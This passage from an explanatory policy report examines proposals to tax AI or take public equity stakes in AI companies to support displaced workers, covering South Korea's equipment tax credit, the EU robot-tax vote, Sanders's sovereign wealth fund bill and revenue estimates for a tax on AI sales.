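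The Trump administration has concentrated on AI skills and limiting state regulation. The Labor Department launched "Make America AI-Ready", a free course in how AI works and how to use it, according to the CHRO Association's *Congress, DOL Move Forward on White House AI Plan*. Unlike the bills, the course is already in place, but it gives displaced workers no income.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking "onerous" state AI laws and called for a single national standard with a minimal burden on companies. Republicans in Congress have combined that goal with proposals for more reporting on jobs. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would have the Labor Department publish quarterly reports on AI's effects on the workforce, according to CFO Dive. A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state AI laws and change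 how employers manage layoffs, as the employment law firm Fisher Phillips describes it in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026).

### State token taxes and the next Congress

Politicians have also proposed token taxes in the states. Tom Steyer included one in his campaign plan for California, and Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, proposed another. Neither has become law. California's next governor takes office in January 2027 and would need the legislature to pass any such tax.

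A token tax would also be harder for a state to collect than for the federal government. A company with offices in California and Nevada could avoid a California tax by buying its AI service through Nevada, unless California based the tax on where the staff who use the service work. A federal law overriding state AI rules could block a state token tax if Congress wrote it to cover taxes as well as regulation.

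Every bill that the current Congress has not passed, including Casar's and both of Warner's, lapses on January 3, 2027, when the members elected in November 2026 take their seats. The sponsors will have to introduce them again. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, so Wyden and Warner also need allies there. Until January 2029, any tax on AI will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

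## What have governments outside the United States done?

No national government appears to have enacted a tax on automated labour by December 2026. South Korea is most often credited with one, but its "robot tax" was a cut in a subsidy for buying robots. The European Parliament voted down a tax on robot owners in 2017. Most governments have instead used existing tools, such as training schemes, unemployment benefits and employment law.

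### South Korea's smaller subsidy

In 2002 South Korea introduced a tax credit for companies that buy equipment to raise productivity, worth a percentage of the equipment's price on top of the usual deductions for its cost. In August 2017 the new government of Moon Jae-in announced that it would cut the credit for large and medium-sized companies from 2018. Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, described the cut as a move that might slow automation, and it became known as a "robot tax".

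The label is misleading because no company owed anything for owning or using a robot. A medium-sized company that bought a $100,000 robot got $3,000 off its tax bill instead of $5,000, so the government still paid part of the price. The credit also covered design software, automatic warehouses and chip-making equipment.

According to Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, the new government wanted to reduce inequality and was withdrawing tax breaks from big companies generally, so slowing automation was not the main purpose. The government also cut big companies' research credits and raised the top rate of income tax.

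Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) reports that South Korea's government raised the credit again for 2020 after cutting it. In January 2021 the government merged it into a general credit for most business equipment, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*.

| Company size | 2017 | 2018–2019 | 2020 | Basic rate since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
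| Medium | 5% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Large | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Medium-sized companies therefore got their old rate back after two years. Large companies still get only 1% on ordinary equipment, but the credit for semiconductor factories is now 20% for them and 30% for small companies. Since January 2026, small companies that build highly automated "smart factories" can also deduct the cost of the equipment over as little as half its normal life. South Korea now subsidises some automation far more generously than it did before the supposed robot tax. Proposals for an actual robot tax have returned, along with proposals for a token tax, according to *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a Korea Times opinion article that opposes both.

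### What the cut did to robots and jobs

Braun and four co-authors used the 2018 change to test what a robot tax might do. They compared companies and industries that lost part of the credit with others that didn't, before and after the change, using data from 2014 to 2021.

After South Korea reduced the tax credit, annual robot installations in Korean industries fell by about 30% relative to the same industries in Japan. Within South Korea, installations fell more in industries where more companies had lost part of the credit. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, which counts installations by industry.

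The two-point cut seems too small to explain a fall of that size. A typical Korean-made robot cost about $22,000, so the cut added about $440, or 2%, to its price. Installations also began to fall in 2017, when the higher credit still applied and companies had a reason to hurry their purchases. Braun suggests that the wider shift in policy may have changed what companies expected from the government, which would make the credit only part of the cause.

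The jobs results come from company accounts. Braun and her co-authors matched affected companies with similar small ones that had kept the full credit. Across the whole sample, employment didn't change by a statistically significant amount. They then split the sample by size and age, because larger and older companies usually find it easier to raise money.

| | Companies short of finance | Companies with easier access to finance |
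|---|---|---|
| Investment | fell by about 5% of total assets | no significant change |
| Number of employees | no significant change | rose by about 4% |
| Total staff costs | no significant change | no significant change |
| Sales | no significant change | rose by about 6% |

A 4% rise means eight more jobs at a company with 200 staff. The total wage bill hardly changed, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. In a 2024 study of the same change, Kang, Lee and Quach found a similar pattern in companies with sales of 50 billion to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million), where employment rose by 3.8% and average earnings fell.

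*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of Braun's study, reports in its abstract that affected firms in general raised employment. Its detailed results support this only for companies with easier access to finance. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, which is plausible because the government paid out less.

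Two other policies make the 4% less certain. The minimum wage rose from 53% to 63% of the median wage between 2017 and 2019. *The economic effects of a rapid increase in the minimum wage* (Doh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that this cut manufacturing employment by 3%. Small companies, which were the comparison group, tend to have more low-paid staff, so the affected companies may look better partly because small ones were hiring less. The small companies' credit also rose to 10% in 2020, which gave them a new reason to buy machines instead of hiring during the last two years of the study.

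Braun reads the sales figures as a sign that the old credit had encouraged wasteful investment in automation. She prefers tax rules that treat all technologies alike and sees little need for a robot tax unless displacement becomes widespread. South Korea is also an unusual place to test a robot tax, because its factories had 1,000 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2021, compared with a world average of about 141. The machines that companies did not buy may therefore have been less useful than they would be elsewhere.

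### The European Parliament's vote

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote the European Parliament's 2017 report on legal rules for robots. Its proposals included a tax on robot owners to support or retrain workers who lost their jobs to robots. The draft also invited EU countries to consider a general basic income, according to BIEN (2017), a network that promotes the idea.

On 16 February 2017 Parliament rejected both ideas and adopted the rest of the resolution, which dealt mainly with issues such as liability for harm caused by robots. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives the result as 396 votes to 123, while Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 to 138. Both figures are for the resolution as a whole, so they don't show how many members wanted the tax. Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the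 right" for refusing an open debate.

The International Federation of Robotics welcomed the outcome and said a robot tax would have damaged competitiveness and employment, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017). Andrus Ansip, then the European commissioner for digital policy, also opposed the tax because technology companies could move to places without one.

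A vote in favour would not have created a tax, because Parliament can only ask the European Commission to propose a law, and the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons. Every member government must also agree to an EU tax, so one country that hoped to attract AI companies could block it.

National politicians had no more success. Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate who finished fifth in the 2017 French presidential election, proposed taxing robots alongside a basic income only for people under 25, il manifesto reported.

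In 2024 Pasquale Tridico, an Italian member of the European Parliament and former head of Italy's social security agency, called for a Europe-wide tax on AI. He admitted that he didn't know how to design it, according to Bloomberg Government, which found in May 2026 that most governments' proposals were similarly vague. Arthur Mensch's proposed levy on AI revenue is more specific, but it is a company's proposal and would fund culture.

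The closest tax already in force is the digital services tax, which several European countries charge on large technology companies' revenue. France's rate is 3%, the same as Dario Amodei suggested for tokens. The tax covers businesses such as online advertising and marketplaces, so it mostly doesn't apply to subscriptions to AI models. Extending it to AI would be simpler than creating a new tax, but the United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies. Canada dropped its version in June 2025 to restart trade talks with Washington.

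### The IMF's advice

Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which advises governments on their finances, recommended against a special tax on AI in June 2024. They argued that it would be hard to run and could discourage investment that makes economies more productive. They recommended that governments:

- reconsider tax breaks that favour software and equipment over workers
- tax capital income more effectively, including capital gains and unusually high profits
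- improve unemployment insurance and training

South Korea's 2018 cut is an example of the first recommendation, although the government had reversed much of the cut before the IMF staff wrote.

The second depends on other countries. The IMF staff pointed to the global minimum tax, an agreement negotiated through the OECD under which large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. In January 2026 the countries involved agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main cross-border rules. Most leading AI developers are American, so the minimum tax now helps other governments less in taxing these developers' profits. A country can still apply its own 15% minimum to the profits they report there, but a developer may report very little profit in countries where it only has customers.

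Value-added tax reaches those sales more easily. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that extending it to digital services not yet covered would be better than a new tax on AI. For most companies the change wouldn't affect automation, because they can reclaim the tax on what they buy. Banks, insurers and private hospitals often can't, since they don't charge it on their own sales. In Britain, where the rate is 20%, an insurer pays £4,000 in value-added tax on a £20,000 AI service and none on a salary. The tax therefore already makes bought-in automation more expensive for these employers, though they can avoid it by building the software themselves.

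### Training and benefits in Singapore and Britain

Since April 2025, Singapore has paid people who lose their jobs up to S$6,000 over six months. The monthly payment starts at S$1,500 and falls to S$750. Claimants must have earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average, and they have to apply for jobs or take part in training. They don't have to show why their employer dismissed them.

Citizens aged 40 and over can also claim half their previous pay, up to S$3,000 a month, while they take certain full-time courses. Beraja and Zorzi's bookkeeper, who can't borrow while she retrains, needs this kind of help.

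The government pays for these schemes mainly from its budget. Employers also contribute to training through a levy of 0.25% of each worker's monthly pay, up to S$11.25.

Britain's levy is larger. Employers pay 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million a year to fund apprenticeships and other training. The government also supports free courses in using AI, which it wants 10 million workers to take by 2030. Neither measure replaces lost pay, so both do more for people who keep their jobs or can retrain quickly than for those who can't.

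### Protection from dismissal in China

Under Chinese labour law, a company can end a contract if a major change in circumstances makes the job impossible to continue and the two sides can't agree on new terms. It then owes the worker a month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal was unlawful, it must pay twice that amount.

In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a man who collected map data by hand and was dismissed after his employer switched to AI. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because adopting AI was the company's own choice, not the kind of change in circumstances the law covers.

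Under the same formula, the $60,000 worker in the earlier example would receive $50,000 if dismissed after ten years of service, or $100,000 if the dismissal were unlawful. The employer would save $44,590 a year by using the $20,000 AI service and recover even the higher amount in a little over two years, so the rule probably wouldn't prevent the dismissal.

It has one advantage over a levy on layoffs, which relies on employers to report their own reasons. Here the employer has to justify the dismissal, and the worker has evidence of what happened in the office and a strong incentive to bring a claim. Like the levy, though, it does nothing for a graduate the company never hires.

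### South Korea pays for hiring

South Korea gives companies a tax credit for adding staff. Until 2025, a small company could claim 14.5 million won (about $10,000) a year for three years for each extra young worker, and a large company could claim 4 million won a year for two years. Since January 2026, the credit has increased with each year the company keeps the worker. Large companies can now claim only for workers beyond the first ten they add, so one that adds 12 gets the credit for two. This limits the money spent on companies that would have hired a few people anyway. The government funds the credit by collecting less corporate tax.

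South Korea also plans a "future response fund", paid for by existing taxes on companies that have done well from AI. Demand for memory chips in AI data centres has brought record profits to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix and much higher tax receipts to the government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*. In July 2026 officials said the fund would pay for AI and semiconductor projects and help young people find housing and work. It was still a proposal in August, according to Business Standard's *South Korea plans chip windfall fund to back youth, AI investment* (2026).

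This is the approach Douglas Holtz-Eakin describes when he says governments can tax AI's gains as ordinary income. But the revenue depends on the price of memory chips rather than the number of people out of work. If the chip boom ended while AI was still displacing workers, the fund would run short as more people needed it. Few countries could copy it, because few have chipmakers of that size.

South Korea's culture ministry is also designing a basic income for artists, modelled on an Irish scheme, and hopes to have a plan by the end of 2026. Its stated aim is to give artists a stable environment to work in. *South Korea Moves to Create a Basic Income for Artists* (Santens, 2026) connects the scheme with AI's effect on work such as graphic design.

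### The cost of relying on wage taxes

Governments can use existing tools more quickly than they can introduce a new tax. South Korea changed the rates of its equipment credit three times in four years without having to define a robot. Singapore can pay benefits without determining how much displacement AI has caused. A training scheme or a hiring credit also gives companies no reason to move abroad, whereas Ansip feared that a robot tax would drive them away.

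The weakness is that the money comes from charges on pay. Singapore's and Britain's training levies work this way, as does unemployment insurance in most European countries. A British company with a £10 million wage bill pays £35,000 a year towards training. If it automates and the bill falls to £7 million, it pays £20,000, although more of its former staff now need to retrain.

Raising the rate to make up the difference could encourage more automation. In *Taxing Labor* (2026), Ku, Schönberg and Schreiner studied a payroll tax rise that EU rules forced on Norway. Companies that faced larger increases cut employment sharply, spent more on research and automated more. Their productivity improved, but a smaller share of their income went to workers.

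## Should the public own part of AI companies instead?

Several politicians and AI executives propose that the public own part of AI companies, so that it gains when income shifts from wages to profits. Companies could donate shares, or Congress could impose an equity tax, which companies pay in shares instead of cash. The most ambitious plan, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would take half of every AI company above a modest size. That stake could be worth trillions of dollars, but shares bring in little cash until someone sells them.

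### A flow or a stake

Taxes on tokens, sales and profits all fall on money that passes through a company in a given year. A stake is a claim on whatever the company will ever pay its owners. Suppose investors value a developer at $800 billion and the government uses only one of three methods.

| | 3% tax on sales | 21% tax on profits | 5% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on $40 billion of sales | $1.2 billion | nothing | no cash, but shares worth $40 billion |
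| $20 billion profit on $100 billion of sales | $3 billion | $4.2 billion | claim on $1 billion of profit |
| Same profit, booked in a low-tax country | $3 billion | perhaps far less | claim on $1 billion of profit |

The tax on profits raises the most when the company earns money at home, but it fails when investors expect the profits later or subsidiaries earn them abroad. Shares keep their claim on profits in all three cases, because their price reflects both expected and foreign profits. Sam Altman made this argument in 2021, when he wrote that profits "can be disguised or deferred or offshored". Existing owners also can't easily cheat the public, since anything that lowers the value of the public's shares lowers the value of their own.

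The stake has weaknesses too. It pays out only when the company declares a dividend or the government sells its shares, and it gives the public no share of the gains at companies that buy AI. In the example of the $60,000 worker, the AI provider makes $5,000 of profit on the service, or $3,950 after corporate tax. Half of that is $1,975 a year, roughly half of the $3,800 the government loses on the job. The public gets none of the employer's $44,590 saving unless it also owns part of the employer.

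### The industry's versions

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by taxes on private land and on every company above a certain size, whether or not it sold AI. Each company would hand over shares worth 2.5% of its market value every year. Landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value a year in dollars, so a family whose house stood on a $150,000 plot would owe $3,750. Every citizen over 18 would get a yearly payment in dollars and company shares to spend as they liked.

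Although the yearly rate is small, the original owners would hold about 78% of the company after ten years and less than half after 28 years.

OpenAI's 2026 version is much gentler on the owners. Its Public Wealth Fund would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) describes the plan under discussion in June, in which AI companies would donate a small part of their equity. Industry sources put that part at 1% to 5%. A donation needs no tax or public spending, but the administration would still probably need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to route them through a body connected to the government.

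Anthropic prefers universal capital accounts, which it lists among the measures for the mildest of its three levels of disruption. Each person would have an investment account, which could hold shares in AI companies. The owner would bear the gains and losses, and no official would vote the shares. The accounts would take time to grow, however. At a 5% return, $1,000 becomes about $1,630 in ten years, which is little help to someone who loses a job in the second year. For extreme unemployment, Anthropic also mentions sovereign wealth models and other ways of sharing equity, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys*.

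### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations.

The company would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would then own half of the 200. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The Treasury would receive every class of share in proportion, so founders with extra voting power couldn't keep their control by giving it only shares with fewer votes.

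Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the company would also have to give the fund a free share for every share it issued later, including those it gives to staff. Suppose a taxed company is worth $10 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and sells $1 billion of new shares to investors. The company is now worth $11 billion, of which the fund owns $5.5 billion and the new investors $1 billion. The earlier private owners' stake falls from $5 billion to $4.5 billion, so raising $1 billion has cost them $500 million. AI developers often raise money, and this rule would push them towards borrowing.

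The $200 million threshold would also give founders near it a strong reason to stop growing their companies, because a start-up with $199 million of AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half the company.

Companies that combine AI with other business would have 90 days to separate the two, and the public would own half of the AI part. That deadline looks unrealistic. The telephone company AT&T agreed in January 1982 to break itself up and took until January 1984 to do it. Google would have to separate its AI models from a search engine that uses them in its answers.

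An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the shares. The president would nominate its seven members, with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The Senate majority leader and the House speaker would supply the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers would choose all the candidates. The president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct.

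The commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors to each board as its shares allow. With exactly half the votes, it could block any decision that needs a majority but couldn't pass one alone. Its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. This control is the only part of the plan that could slow displacement directly, because a director could oppose a product designed to replace workers, while a passive shareholding gives employers no reason to keep them.

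### Where would the $1,000 come from?

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 342 million people. This would replace 1.7% of the pay of someone who had lost a $60,000 job.

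The estimate relies on a broad definition of an AI company. In June, private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion, and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Half of their combined value is about $1.8 trillion. The other $5 trillion or so would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and the AI parts of the big technology groups.

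| Public stake | Value | 5% a year, per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, as its reported offer | $42.6 billion | about $6 |
| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | about $100 |
| 50% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | $1.8 trillion | about $260 |
| 50% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | about $1,020 |

A payout rate of 5% is not extreme for an investment fund. Alaska's oil fund, the usual American comparison, pays out about that much each year. But it holds a wide mix of assets that it can sell, and most of the payout goes to state services. The $1,000 that each Alaskan received in 2025 used less than 1% of the fund, which was worth $89 billion according to the Senate office's summary of the bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

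The AI fund would have difficulty finding cash for its payouts. Under the bill, no payout may require the sale of shares, so the natural source is dividends. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year, about a fifth of the combined profits of all US businesses. Large American companies typically pay a little over 1% of their market value in dividends, and some of the AI developers are losing money. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, or about $245 a person.

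The commission could choose to sell anyway. Raising $350 billion a year would mean selling more than four times as much stock annually as SpaceX hoped to raise in the largest flotation in history. If the commission sold 5% of its holding each year, the public's share of the companies would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. Buyers would also offer less if they knew the commission had to sell.

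The payments wouldn't be automatic either, because the bill only authorises them. Congress would have to approve the money each year and decide how to split it between cheques and spending on health care, education or housing. Alaska's cheque fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

Sanders told the Associated Press, in an article republished by Newsday (2026), that the public would lose no money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". He is right in the sense that taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but if share prices halved, a $1,020 payment would fall to $510. Many Americans would also lose money when the tax took effect, because pension funds own shares in these companies. A saver with $10,000 in the affected shares would lose around $5,000, or nearly five years of payments.

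### The article behind the bill

The idea came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis. Their article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, connects public ownership to four harms: developers' use of other people's work without permission, lost jobs, discrimination by algorithms, and the concentration of wealth. Sanders proposed public stakes after seeing the article, according to Coy's New York Times column *The Big Disagreement*.

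They chose shares for much the same reasons as Altman, and because an equity tax can apply to a non-profit organisation that pays no income tax. The equity tax would come on top of corporate tax.

They considered three forms of payment. A company could issue the same kinds of shares it already has, move its AI into a new entity and give the public a stake in it, or create a special share with fixed rights to profits, votes or board seats. Sanders combined the first two by giving the public the same kinds of shares as existing owners and requiring companies to separate their AI business.

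He went much further than the article on the size of the stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that they "do not envision a controlling interest", and they want the tax levied only once because even a low annual rate could eventually give the public control, as Altman's 2.5% would. They set no rate, but say it should give the public enough influence to address the harms and enough profit to compensate people, while driving away as little private investment as possible. They accept that the tax would slow AI somewhat by making investment less attractive and letting public directors delay some projects.

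Their article also says that the fund should keep its shares and borrow against them when it needs cash. After Sanders introduced the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that a 50% stake is large enough for the fund to sell shares regularly without losing its influence. Selling shares would provide cash for a while, but a commission that started with exactly half the votes would lose its veto with the first sale unless it sold non-voting shares.

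### Altman, Trump and the voluntary alternative

Nolan reports that Altman had been privately pitching government ownership to administration officials since early 2025. On June 5, 2026, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that the public would become a partner in the companies. Five days later, he said in the Oval Office that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", and that the public would become "very rich".

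Altman met Sanders in the same weeks and supported some public ownership in principle, but people in the room told the Associated Press that the two remained far apart on its size. Sanders later said that Altman and Trump might offer 5% of profits to "buy off the public". Altman had suggested shares rather than profits. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of July 2 that he had suggested a 5% stake from each leading AI company.

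That report described talks but no agreement. Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration in June, according to a person close to the company whom Nolan cites, and Trump's announcement had caught it off guard. The bill nevertheless lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. For Anthropic, it relies on the company's 2025 options paper, which Anthropic said did not necessarily represent its views. Musk proposed federal cheques, with no shares involved.

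Support for the general idea ranges from Sanders to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, who also wants to force companies to hand over half. The bill has not advanced since it went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz oppose a voluntary deal. They expect companies to offer non-voting shares, or a contract that a later administration could cancel, and to want lighter regulation in return. A company that gives away a 5% stake probably would expect something in return. But a voluntary stake would also leave founders and investors with most of their reasons to build the company, and it would avoid the legal challenges that a 50% tax would face.

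### Could companies avoid it?

If a company moved its headquarters abroad, the bill would keep taxing it as American when its old shareholders still owned more than half of the new foreign parent, or when its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. The bill makes an exception for groups with substantial business in the new home country. The rule should stop moves that happen only on paper, but it wouldn't stop founders from starting new companies in London or Toronto, or investors from backing them.

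The plan would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. The definition covers "any corporation", but the Treasury has little power to make a Chinese company issue shares to it. American companies would therefore compete at home against rivals that had given up no shares.

Companies could also dispute whether they sell AI. The bill borrows an idea from Bearer-Friend and Polcz and would require large customers to report purchases from AI businesses above about $25 million a year, so the Treasury wouldn't have to rely on the sellers' own reports. A company that underpaid would face a penalty based on a 60% stake.

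Officials would not have to value a private company to collect a tax in shares, as they would for a wealth tax paid in cash. Reboot's *Equity Tax* gives the example of a company with 20 billion shares, which would pay a 1.5% tax by issuing 300 million more, whatever a share was worth. But payouts would depend on the fund's market value, so the Treasury would have to estimate the price of unlisted companies at least once a year. Overvaluing them by $1 trillion would raise that year's authorised payout by $50 billion.

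### Is it legal?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair value when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax. Owners would argue that seizing half a company is a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that lawsuit and reply that new shares dilute the old ones without confiscating them. They also point to a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

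A court may also ask whether the asset is fungible, meaning interchangeable like money. Shares that trade on a stock exchange come close, although no court has decided the point. Shares in an unlisted company are less like cash, so the government's case would be stronger against companies that have gone public. Courts are more likely to find a taking when a measure falls on a few parties, concerns one particular kind of property and serves a special purpose. The bill arguably does all three, which would help the owners.

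The other danger is a rule that Congress must divide any "direct" federal tax among the states by population, which is unworkable for a tax on companies clustered in California. The bill calls its tax an excise, a type of tax exempt from the rule, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that in economic effect it resembles a property tax. The oyster case doesn't help because it involved a state tax, which the rule doesn't cover. A smaller compulsory stake would face the same question, so the donated shares in OpenAI's plan are legally much safer than any compulsory version.

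### An owner that is also the regulator

The government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute's argument that it can't do those jobs neutrally while owning part of the companies. Voters would have a conflict of interest too. If a safety regulator delayed a powerful model and AI shares fell by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion and each person's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Politicians would hear about the smaller payments, while any accident the delay had prevented would go unnoticed. Removing the voting rights from the public's shares wouldn't help, because the payments would still depend on the share price.

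The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that the bill could also harm competition. The government would have directors on the boards of rival companies, all with the same five goals, while American law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating rivals, but it would be hard to prove that directors with the same goals had coordinated. The forum also warns that companies could use their government directors to win contracts or to lobby for rules that keep out newcomers.

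Sanders's bill includes some safeguards against conflicts of interest. The commission would be separate from the safety regulators and would publish its votes every quarter. Its members couldn't own AI shares, and they couldn't work for an AI company for five years after leaving the commission. The fund could never bail out an AI company. These rules would do more to prevent corruption than to address the public's own financial interest in AI's success.

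Spreading the fund's money across the whole economy would reduce that interest, since a setback for AI companies would matter much less to the fund. Norway invests its oil money this way. The fund could do the same by gradually exchanging AI shares for others, but it would give up the votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

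## How much would these taxes raise, and when should they start?

A public stake in AI companies might take years to produce much cash, while a tax on AI sales would raise money from its first year. At the 3% rate Dario Amodei suggested, OpenAI and Anthropic together would owe about $4 billion a year on their latest revenue figures, less than a quarter of what the government would lose if payroll tax receipts fell by 1%. AI revenue could grow enough to close that gap by 2028, but growth that comes from replacing workers would reduce payroll tax receipts and widen it.

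### What 3% would raise now

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, so it would owe $1.5 billion. That figure hadn't grown for two months and was about 20% below the company's own target (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Anthropic would owe $2.4 billion, based on the revenue of $81 billion a year that it reported to the US securities regulator for October 31 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*).

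Both numbers are run rates, which project a year's revenue from a recent period, sometimes a single month. The tax would apply to actual sales. Anthropic's were $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so it would have owed $510 million. It made an operating loss that quarter, so a tax on profits would probably have collected nothing.

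Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If a customer pays $100 and the developer receives $20, a 3% tax on reported revenue would be $3 for Anthropic and 60 cents for OpenAI. Congress would have to choose one rule for both, and taxing the full price would raise more.

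| What the tax covers | Yearly revenue | Yield at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Both | $131 billion | $3.9 billion |
| All generative AI, August 2026 | about $200 billion | $6 billion |

The last row is an estimate by the research firm Exponential View, which You and Bye cite. Adding up companies' own figures would overstate the total. For example, Microsoft told investors that its AI business had passed $37 billion a year in the quarter to March, but some of that probably comes from reselling OpenAI's models. The $200 billion is a worldwide figure. If American customers accounted for half of it, a tax on sales to them would raise $3 billion. A US tax would reach little of what Chinese developers earn at home, but the six leading ones together take in only about a tenth as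 much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Two plans aimed at data centres would raise somewhat less. Representative Salinas expects $1.76 billion a year from her electricity tax, and the Tax Foundation's estimate for Senator Warner's slower deductions averages about $3 billion a year over ten years. Broader taxes raise much more. Corporate tax brings in $404 billion at 21%, so one extra percentage point would raise about $19 billion if companies didn't change their behaviour, nearly five times as much as the 3% tax on both developers.

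### What the money would have to cover

US payroll taxes raise $1.8 trillion a year, so a 1% fall in pay would cost $18 billion. With a 3% tax on AI revenue, replacing that would take $600 billion of revenue. If about four fifths of income tax comes from wages and pensions, the same fall in pay would also reduce income tax by up to $22 billion, and replacing both losses would take about $1.3 trillion of AI revenue. In the Windfall Trust's worst case, reported by Bloomberg Government, displacement cuts tax revenue in developed countries by 15%. For the US federal government, that would be $840 billion a year.

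Longer unemployment insurance is the cheapest form of large-scale support. At $450 a week, 26 extra weeks cost $11,700 per person. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so each percentage point of unemployment is 1.7 million people, and giving them all the extra weeks would cost about $20 billion. A severe slump costs much more. In fiscal 2010, with unemployment near 10%, the federal government and the states paid out about $160 billion in unemployment benefits of all kinds.

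A basic income is far more expensive because it also goes to people with jobs. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year.

| Need | Yearly cost | AI revenue needed at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 1% of payroll tax | $18 billion | $600 billion |
| 26 more weeks of benefit for 1.7 million people | $20 billion | $660 billion |
| All unemployment benefits, as in 2010 | $160 billion | $5.3 trillion |
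| Replace 15% of federal revenue | $840 billion | $28 trillion |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | $3.2 trillion | $108 trillion |

The last figure is more than three times the size of the US economy. Today's $3.9 billion would come to about $15 a year for each adult.

The tax looks more useful for a small programme. It would fund payments of $1,000 a month to about 330,000 displaced workers, or cover Mittal and Manning's $700 million scheme more than five times over. The Cato Institute (2026) points out that even a 100% tax on the $1.4 trillion in AI spending projected for next year would not cover the federal deficit. That is true, but the main proposals for a tax on AI have the narrower aim of helping people who lose work. A 3% tax on the same spending would raise $42 billion, enough for extra benefits for about 3.6 million people. However, much of that spending goes into building data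 centres, so this tax would discourage investment more than Amodei's version would.

### If AI revenue keeps growing

You and Bye found that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $6.5 billion a year at the start of 2025 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. They think growth could slow as it has at other technology companies, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50%, then to between 20% and 30%. The slowdown may have begun. Combined revenue rose from $105 billion to $131 billion in about three months, a pace of roughly 2.4 times a year, and OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing for now.

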